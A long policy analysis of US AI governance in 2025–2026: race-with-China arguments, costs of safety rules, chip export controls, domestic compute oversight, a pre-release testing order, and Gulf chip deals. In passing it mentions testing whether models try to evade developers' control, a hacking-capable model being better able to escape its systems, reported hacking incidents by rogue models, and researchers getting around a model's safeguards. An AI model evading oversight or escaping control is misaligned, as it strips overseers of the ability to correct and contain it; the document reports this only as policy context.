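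The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). Two non-profits that already run such tests spend perhaps $20 million a year between them. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that he expected a future flagship model to cost. People at AI companies told him that 1% of the model's cost was more realistic, mostly because of complexity, staffing and delay. He added another 1% for the outside audits and chip-location checks that safety advocates were likely to ask for next. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage over China in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage gives America a lead of one to two years, so by his figures the rules would shorten that lead by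 less than a week.

This is one blogger's rough estimate, and it covers laws that mainly require testing and disclosure. A law that made companies wait for a regulator's approval could slow them down far more. Abiri recounts that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while China's regulators finished a compulsory security assessment. A similar delay in America could use up most of the lead. But the race argument also assumes that China won't burden its own companies, and in this case it did. Most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

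Alexander worries more about laws that burden the people who use AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether their AI systems discriminate. He believes China hopes to win by adopting AI faster, so rules like this could hurt America where China is strongest. He also thinks chip sales to China matter far more than any safety law. The Institute for Progress estimates that allowing them could cut America's advantage in newly added computing power from about thirtyfold to about twofold.

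### Whether a Chinese victory is worse than the risks of haste

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also fear that China will win the AI race. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", though by September 2026 he was proposing a slowdown, which Trump dismissed. Rendall and colleagues agree that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, but they point out that an American monopoly could also produce an American dictator, and that America might race and still lose. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research, takes people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

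The choice also depends on how much a rule changes the chances of each outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that repealing a testing law saves a week, which lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 points. Repeal then makes sense only to someone who thinks a Chinese victory is at least five times as bad as a catastrophe. If America paused alone for two years, it would probably lose its whole lead, so a hawk who takes the danger of AI seriously could still reasonably oppose the pause. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long American pause than against a law like SB 53, although its supporters have used it against both.

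### The claim that deregulation makes America less secure

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the race argument fails even for someone who cares only about national security. If rivals and criminals get each new capability within months, a country that builds AI without safeguards has helped arm them.

Abiri argues that if each country drops its AI rules because it fears that the others will, all of them will be exposed to AI's dangers, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation". The first dangers are fake videos, propaganda and phishing emails. The usual remedies are labels that record where a file came from, disclosure rules for online platforms, and legal liability, all of which depend on regulation. Over the next few years, the greater worry is that AI will help small groups make biological weapons. Governments would want companies to test their models for this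 risk and laboratories to screen DNA orders. Later still, someone might release a misaligned AGI that nobody could recall or repair.

Abiri's claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation is less convincing. One example is a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision, which cut companies' authorisation time by 40%. Another is the American drug regulator's median review time, which fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but neither shows that it is faster than the hawks' alternative of little or no regulation.

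A hawk can also argue that the spread of AI is a reason to build it faster. American rules don't bind DeepSeek, and labeling videos from American models does nothing about videos from a Chinese open-weight model. If dangerous capabilities are coming from abroad anyway, it helps America to have them first. If an American model can find software flaws months before a Chinese one can, American companies have those months to fix them. Kimi K3's low hacking score suggests that they do have some time, but they will have less if America's lead shrinks. Bessent makes a related argument about diplomacy. In 2026 he said that America and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead, Axios reported.

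This is probably the hawks' best answer, and it is a good reason to stay ahead, but it doesn't justify dropping safety rules altogether. Companies can use the extra months only if someone tests new models before release and warns them about what the models can do. They would also lose those months if Chinese spies stole an American model's weights.

### Hawks who want speed and hawks who also want security

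Some hawks want to build AI as fast as possible and, like Andreessen and Cruz, treat regulation as a handicap. JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Other hawks want to win the race but also want protection from the AI it produces. In a 2026 letter to administration officials, Banks described a "dual mandate" of beating China while "navigating critical security challenges along the way".

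Hawks of the second kind should find parts of the safety agenda attractive. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, which helps guard against Chinese spies as well as other thieves. Chip-location checks would make smuggling harder now and would help enforce a future pause.

Some companies have moved in this direction too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules could burden companies and undermine national security. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that if enough big states passed similar laws, they would in effect create a national standard. OpenAI may simply prefer matching state laws to a messier alternative, but it evidently doesn't expect safety reports to make it lose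 the race.

Security hawks and safety advocates will still disagree about rules that shrink the lead over China, such as one that requires a company to stop training when its model behaves alarmingly. A hawk who worries about spies and hackers but not about loss of control has little reason to accept such a rule.

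## Controlling chips abroad while opposing oversight of computing at home

Many China hawks support the export controls that require Nvidia to get the US government's permission to sell its best chips to companies in China. They also like that an American company can buy a hundred thousand of the same chips with no federal law requiring it to say what it trains on them. Safety advocates mostly support the controls on China, but they also want domestic compute oversight, meaning rules that make American companies report, test or license their largest training runs or the resulting models.

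### How an export licence for chips works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. An exporter first works out whether its chip is powerful enough to need one. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the control list.

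The exporter then checks where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, sales to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence wherever the buyer takes delivery, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS repeated this rule in guidance in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on export license applications together with other departments, including Defense and State, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy it applies. The policy for China used to be a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched some chips to case-by-case review, which is how the H200 became legal to sell there.

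Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company may ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it sells for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

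BIS can also tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product by sending it an "is-informed" letter. In June 2026, the government used one against an American AI company.

### How oversight at home would work

A domestic system would start with a threshold, usually the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer that expected to pass the threshold would report the training run to the government. Government testers or outside auditors would then examine the model, for example to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it tries to evade its developers' control. A reporting scheme would require nothing more, but a licensing scheme would also bar the developer from releasing the model until the government accepted the results.

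Both this system and the export licence depend on large training runs needing a great many chips, which are physical objects that very few companies make. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer needs about 29,000 H200s to do that much work in 100 days if the chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is fairly typical. Buying that many chips leaves invoices, and the building that houses them needs its own large supply of electricity. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border in a way they cannot with ideas.

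The tracing is far from perfect. More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises data from the chip research firm of that name. Tracing should work better in the United States, because American AI companies have known addresses, auditors and executives whom a court can summon, all of which smugglers try to avoid having.

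A compute threshold is also a crude guide to danger. Developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of capable models each year. But developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, so a threshold can apply before there is a model to test. This matters to safety advocates who fear losing control of a model during training or while its developer is using it in-house, because a test just before release would come too late to prevent either.

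### Biden's reporting rule and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

President Biden tried the reporting approach in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training run of more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model's weights, and hand over the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of the main threshold, so Biden's staff were writing for the next generation of models. The order didn't give the government power to stop a training run or a release.

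The order also required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. Hawks had good reason to support this, since it would have shown Washington which Chinese companies were training models on American machines. Commerce proposed rules but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025. Trump had campaigned against what he called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Washington didn't restrict remote access to chips until almost two years after the order was revoked.

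In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could ask a developer for the model's code, weights and training data, and would test for dangers that safety advocates worry about, including loss of control. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

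The bill is stricter than Biden's order because a company that refused to cooperate couldn't legally release its model. But it isn't quite a licensing law, because the model wouldn't have to pass any test. The department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licences. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

### The June 2026 order on access to models before release

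The Trump administration returned to the subject because of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

Trump called the event off hours before it was due to start. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, and other technology leaders derailed it. The loudest objection, that the order would slow American developers in the race with China, prevailed for the moment. Trump told reporters that America was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, observed that a few calls were enough to stop the draft even though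 it had disclaimed any mandatory authority.

Trump signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. It would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) places duties on government agencies and none on AI companies. The agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The aim of choosing them together is to get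 the model early to the people who defend banks, hospitals and utilities. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The design suits hawks better than safety advocates in two ways. Its threshold is hacking ability, which nobody can measure until a model exists, whereas Biden's order used a compute threshold. The NSA makes the decision instead of CAISI, the civilian office that had done most of the government's testing. Loss of control isn't on the list of things to measure, though the hacking test may catch some of that danger because a model that can break into other people's computers is better able to escape the ones it runs on.

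Safety advocates were still pleased. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, told NOTUS that the order was an immense shift for a White House that had spent the previous year rejecting AI safety as a concern. The order also had support inside the administration. Treasury is first in the order's list of responsible departments and later helped write the November rule on Chinese access to chips, so it had a leading part in both policies.

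### Whether the result is a licensing system

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos or a related model, Fable. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

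Export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, thus took an American product away from Americans. The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. BIS had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

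On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos again. The same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group, and Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the Anthropic directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI got what Axios called a green light for a broad launch on 8 July.

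Critics from several political camps concluded that the voluntary scheme was in practice a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) in June. The essay argued that events had confirmed its author's earlier warning of "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." The liberal Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. It also noted that Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, and warned that a president could use the same power to reward friends and punish enemies. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) has made a similar argument about politically disfavoured companies.

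The critics are right about those few weeks. Anthropic was under a literal licence requirement for 18 days, and OpenAI delayed a general release until officials agreed to it. It's less clear that this amounts to a licensing system. A company that applies for an ordinary licence knows what it has to show and can usually challenge a refusal. Here, officials acted case by case and relented within three weeks both times. The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published it in September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether government approval had become routine. The evidence fits "an informal power to delay releases" better than "licensing", though the effect on a company might be the same.

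Safety advocates have their own reasons to dislike this. The government can hold up a model without showing that it is dangerous, or approve one without giving a reason. Anthropic responded, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with disclosure and court review. Both proposals would give officials more formal authority than the June order did.

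The White House still describes its policy as a partnership with AI companies. On 29 September it announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

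### The November rule on remote access and the defence bill

While the administration insisted that its oversight at home was voluntary, it tightened the controls on China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in countries such as Malaysia to rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

BIS had already issued opinions that remote use isn't an export, so it couldn't easily regulate renting itself. The rule controls the hardware instead. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also needs one if the data centre takes on such customers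 later. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, and linked data centres count as one.

That is about 760 H200s, which would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The export threshold measures computing capacity, while the one in Biden's order measured total work. But for a run that lasts 100 days, an American company would have had to report under Biden's order only if it used about 40 times as many chips as the number at which a Chinese customer's supplier needs a licence.

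Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US-headquartered companies are exempt as long as monthly reports go to the government. Online shops and social media companies can also keep using the chips to recommend products and posts. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

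The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese labs to do more of their training inside China. A hawk can accept that, because the labs will have fewer good chips there. A safety advocate may be less happy, since the most worrying training runs would then take place where outsiders can see least.

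The same rule formally scrapped the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, which hawks might have been expected to keep. Biden's officials had created the requirement in January 2025, and the Trump administration never enforced it. Weights are the result of all the computing power used in training, so it's a little odd to require a licence for 760 rented chips but not for the finished model.

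Congress may soon tighten chip controls further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They are the AI OVERWATCH Act; the Chip Security Act, which deals with checking where chips are; and the MATCH Act, which aims to get the Netherlands and other allies to align with the US on sales of chipmaking machines.

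Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Senate version of the OVERWATCH Act, which Jim Banks has championed, would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, though neither chamber had voted on the final text by 5 December.

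### Whether the hawks' position is consistent

A country can consistently want more of something for itself and less of it for a rival. America restricts exports of fighter jets and buys many for its own air force, and hawks think about computing power in the same way. In their view, chips in China may help to design missiles or track dissidents. Keeping chips in America makes the country richer and stronger, and the companies that own them have to obey American courts.

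Controlling chips abroad while opposing oversight of computing at home makes sense if the danger of AI comes from what its owners want to do with it. But if a model escapes its developers' control, it makes little difference whether they work in China or the United States. Someone who takes this possibility seriously has, if anything, more reason to watch American training runs than Chinese ones, because American companies are ahead and will probably reach the dangerous abilities first.

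A hawk who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can reject this without contradicting himself, but his views on China don't support that prediction. The prediction has also become harder to defend. The Center for American Progress mentions numerous recently disclosed incidents of hacking by rogue models. None was a catastrophe, but they are the kind of incident one would expect to see before a catastrophe if the safety advocates were right.

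Hawks also object that oversight would slow America down, which is a weak argument against a duty to report. The November rule already relies on monthly reports about chips that go to American companies in five countries, so the administration must consider this sort of paperwork tolerable. It would be hard to explain why the government should know which chips an American company has installed in Malaysia but not which models it is training in Texas.

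The hawks' best objection is probably that officials would abuse the power to oversee domestic computing, and the Anthropic episode makes this easy to believe. But in that episode, officials used export powers from a 2018 law that hawks rely on for the chip controls. American companies still faced domestic oversight without a law designed for it, because when the government became alarmed, it used a law written for another purpose, with no agreed test for when a model was safe enough to release.

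Washington also has a practical reason to withhold chips from Chinese laboratories but not American ones, since it can inspect a laboratory in California but not one in Beijing. This is a good reason to use gentler tools at home, such as reporting and testing, but it doesn't justify having no oversight.

Several China hawks support both chip controls abroad and oversight of AI at home. Hawley is the clearest case. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off nearly all trade and joint research in AI with China, and eight months later he proposed compulsory testing of American models. His 2023 framework with Blumenthal had already called for both licences for powerful models and export controls against China. Mitt Romney, a long-standing China hawk, worked in his last year in the Senate on a bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical,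 nuclear and hacking risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tight chip controls, and his company wants the government to have a lawful way to block unsafe models, even after the government switched off two of Anthropic's.

Banks's position is less clear. He has spoken of a "dual mandate", but the bill he has pushed hardest concerns only what China can buy. Many hawks probably hold similar views. They would let the NSA test an American model for its ability to hack, and might accept a requirement to report large training runs if it came with help against Chinese spies.

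## Selling AI chips to the Gulf states

People who agree on keeping advanced chips out of China still have to decide who else should get them, and the Gulf has been the hardest case. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are American partners with plenty of money and energy, but they are also monarchies with close ties to Chinese technology companies. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia from sending them its best chips for fear the chips would end up in China, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*.

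### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then exempted or limited each country according to how much the US government trusted it. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compares the rule's three tiers to travelling first class, travelling coach and having no ticket.

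Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they liked, while the existing restrictions on China and other "countries of concern" continued. Nearly every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, was in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement to bring its export controls and technology security into line with America's.

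The caps were looser than they sound. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several kinds of purchase that didn't count towards them. Anyone could order up to about 1,700 chips without a licence. A company from a middle-tier country that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Trusted companies from America and its close allies could put up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in a middle-tier country.

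The rule offered something to both hawks and safety advocates. The caps limited how many chips could leak to China. The 7% limit let trusted companies expand abroad while, in the White House's words, "keeping frontier training at home". The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose weights are kept private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies that wanted the larger allowances had to meet a strict federal cloud-security standard at their data centres and vet their staff and suppliers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

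Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's requirements. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce them and would replace the rule. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

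### What the Gulf states were promised and what they have received

Two days after the administration dropped the rule, Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 10-square-mile AI campus. It would start with 1 gigawatt of power and eventually use 5. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the full campus could run about 2.5 million chips, or fifty times the basic cap for a country under Biden's rule.

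The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the main conditions. The UAE promised to stop anyone from diverting the technology and to work with Washington to check customers' identities. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

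The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, as G42 (2025) said when it got its first large chip approval.

Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is the Saudi counterpart to G42. Washington announced sales of hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and in September 2026 was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost about $180 billion, so Humain still has to raise most of the money.

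The chips arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, a small fraction of what a 5-gigawatt campus would hold. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Humain had some chips by December, but G42 had received only a first batch by July 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4% of the planned campus, as due in 2026.

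By then, Washington had removed much of the licensing paperwork. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July, lets the Emirati government, G42 and a related company, Core42, import AI chips without a licence. American companies operating there, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can do the same, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. Other Emirati companies still need licences, and the rule does not ease the requirements for Saudi Arabia.

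G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means, as Morgan Lewis points out. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

### The case for the deals

Supporters of the sales argue that if America won't sell to the Gulf, China will. ECFR recounts that after the 2023 restrictions, Chinese companies offered Gulf governments AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Huawei tried to sell its own AI chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). Transformer reported that David Sacks defined winning the race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Once a government has built its services on one country's chips and software, replacing them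 is expensive, so an early sale could give the seller lasting influence.

This argument is weaker for chips than for the rest of the technology. Huawei makes too few chips to have filled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. But Huawei could have supplied a smaller campus, and Chinese companies could have provided the cloud services and models. Supporters can also reasonably worry about what Huawei will be able to sell in five years.

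The deals also bring in capital and energy. Data centres need enormous amounts of both, and the Gulf has plenty, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes. The Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for fast service. The UAE has also promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, and has pledged $1.4 trillion to the American economy as a whole.

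It's hard to tell how much of this investment the deals have caused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (July 2026) said that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitments, but not how much it had already spent. Some Gulf money is also going elsewhere. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. Leber and colleagues read this as a sign that the UAE wants options outside the American and Chinese systems.

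### Why security hawks objected

Security hawks had distrusted G42 for years. In 2024 the House committee on competition with China investigated the company's Chinese ties. According to OCPL's *United Arab Emirates*, the committee proposed adding G42 and 13 connected companies to the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. G42 reportedly agreed to stop working with China altogether as it prepared a partnership with Microsoft, but the hawks could not verify much of this.

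Critics of the sales worried that smugglers would divert chips from the Gulf to China. Smuggling is a real problem elsewhere, but chips are hard to steal from a campus that American companies help run, because they sit in large racks at known addresses where inspectors can count them.

Remote access is harder to detect by counting chips, since a Chinese company can rent them without moving any. The licences for the early shipments limited such access. Leber and colleagues point out that those limits disappeared too when Washington let G42 import chips without licences. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies worldwide, so it probably restored much of what hawks had lost.

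Critics also thought Washington got too little in return for its approval. According to Leber and colleagues, in July 2026 the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. In the rule, Washington also promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, a firm that had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Howard Lutnick testify about the rule and its security risks. ServerNews adds that Trump declared $263 million from selling part of his stake in World Liberty. None of this proves that money influenced the rule, but it gives hawks a reason to doubt that officials weighed the risks carefully.

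Another objection is that the sales could make America dependent on the Gulf, even if no chip or password ever reached China. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025) argued that America had only just freed itself from depending on the region's oil and shouldn't start depending on it for AI. If American companies came to need Emirati data centres, the UAE could ask for favours in return for keeping them running.

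### Why safety advocates had other fears

Safety advocates who want tight control of advanced AI have their own reasons to oppose the deals. One is the risk that model weights will be stolen, which concerns them largely regardless of whether the thief is Chinese. A company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there, which gives thieves another place to attack. Leber and colleagues warn that the July 2026 rule may make weights harder to protect, because the US government now has less legal authority over Gulf data centres and sees less of what happens in them.

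The deals could also put frontier training outside American control. Even G42's first licence covered enough chips for a training run to pass the threshold in Biden's reporting order within 100 days. The United States can still regulate an American company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi, but it has much less power over an Emirati company that trains one on its own chips. If Washington ever ordered a pause, it would have to persuade the UAE to join.

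The last fear is that autocrats will gain powerful AI. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could use the technology for surveillance, repression or war. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, according to Transformer. The Gulf deals offer the benefits without requiring political change.

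David Feith's warning about what AI lets governments do to individuals applies to an Emirati ruler with American chips as well as to Beijing, so it should make the Gulf deals trouble hawks too. But the hawks' main objections to these deals concern China, and a hawk might accept an authoritarian partner to keep it from aligning with Beijing, much as American governments accepted such partners during the Cold War.

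### Who disagrees with whom

The widest split over the deals is among people who say they want to beat China. Sacks and others who favor promoting exports see each chip sold to the Gulf as a gain for America, while security hawks worry that it could leak to China. Phenomenal World describes a split in the White House between national security experts and the Silicon Valley business elite, who had quarrelled in much the same way over selling H20 chips to China.

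Even so, the two sides partly agree. Biden's officials also wrote that they wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and their rule would have allowed large sales to the Gulf. The two sides disagree about how many chips to sell and what conditions buyers should meet first. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that the partnerships could become a model for responsible American-led AI abroad, but that they would be American-led in name only without proper governance and continuing American leverage.

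Security hawks and safety advocates can both oppose the current deals, but they would want different changes. Suppose American inspectors count every chip on the Abu Dhabi campus, no Chinese customer can log in, and G42 has cut all ties with China. An American company then trains its most powerful model there and stores the weights on site. Most of the hawks' objections would be gone, and some hawks would welcome the extra computing power. Safety advocates would still worry about who could seize the model, who could stop the training, and whether the campus was making AI advance faster than researchers could make it safe.

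Suppose the campus were allowed to run only older models, nobody could train a frontier model there, and the weights of the most powerful models stayed in America. A safety advocate might accept this even if a quarter of the customers were Chinese, provided that someone monitored them for dangerous uses. A hawk wouldn't, because Chinese companies would get computing power that they can't easily get at home.

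The Diffusion Rule contained protections that mattered to hawks and others that mattered to safety advocates. The terms announced in May 2025 kept the ones hawks cared about most, such as promises to prevent diversion and check customers, but set no limit on the size of training runs. In July 2026 the UAE's most important companies were freed even from the conditions attached to their licences. Security standards for model weights would be the easiest condition for hawks and safety advocates to demand together, because the same measures protect against theft by Chinese spies and by anyone else.

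### What the war on Iran changed

On 28 February 2026, America and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and has also come under attack.

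Emirati officials responded by reconsidering the whole campus. People who spoke to Reuters for the report in The Straits Times said the first gigawatt will probably go ahead at the current site, with better protection, but the rest is likely to be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Nobody has said publicly what the changes would cost.

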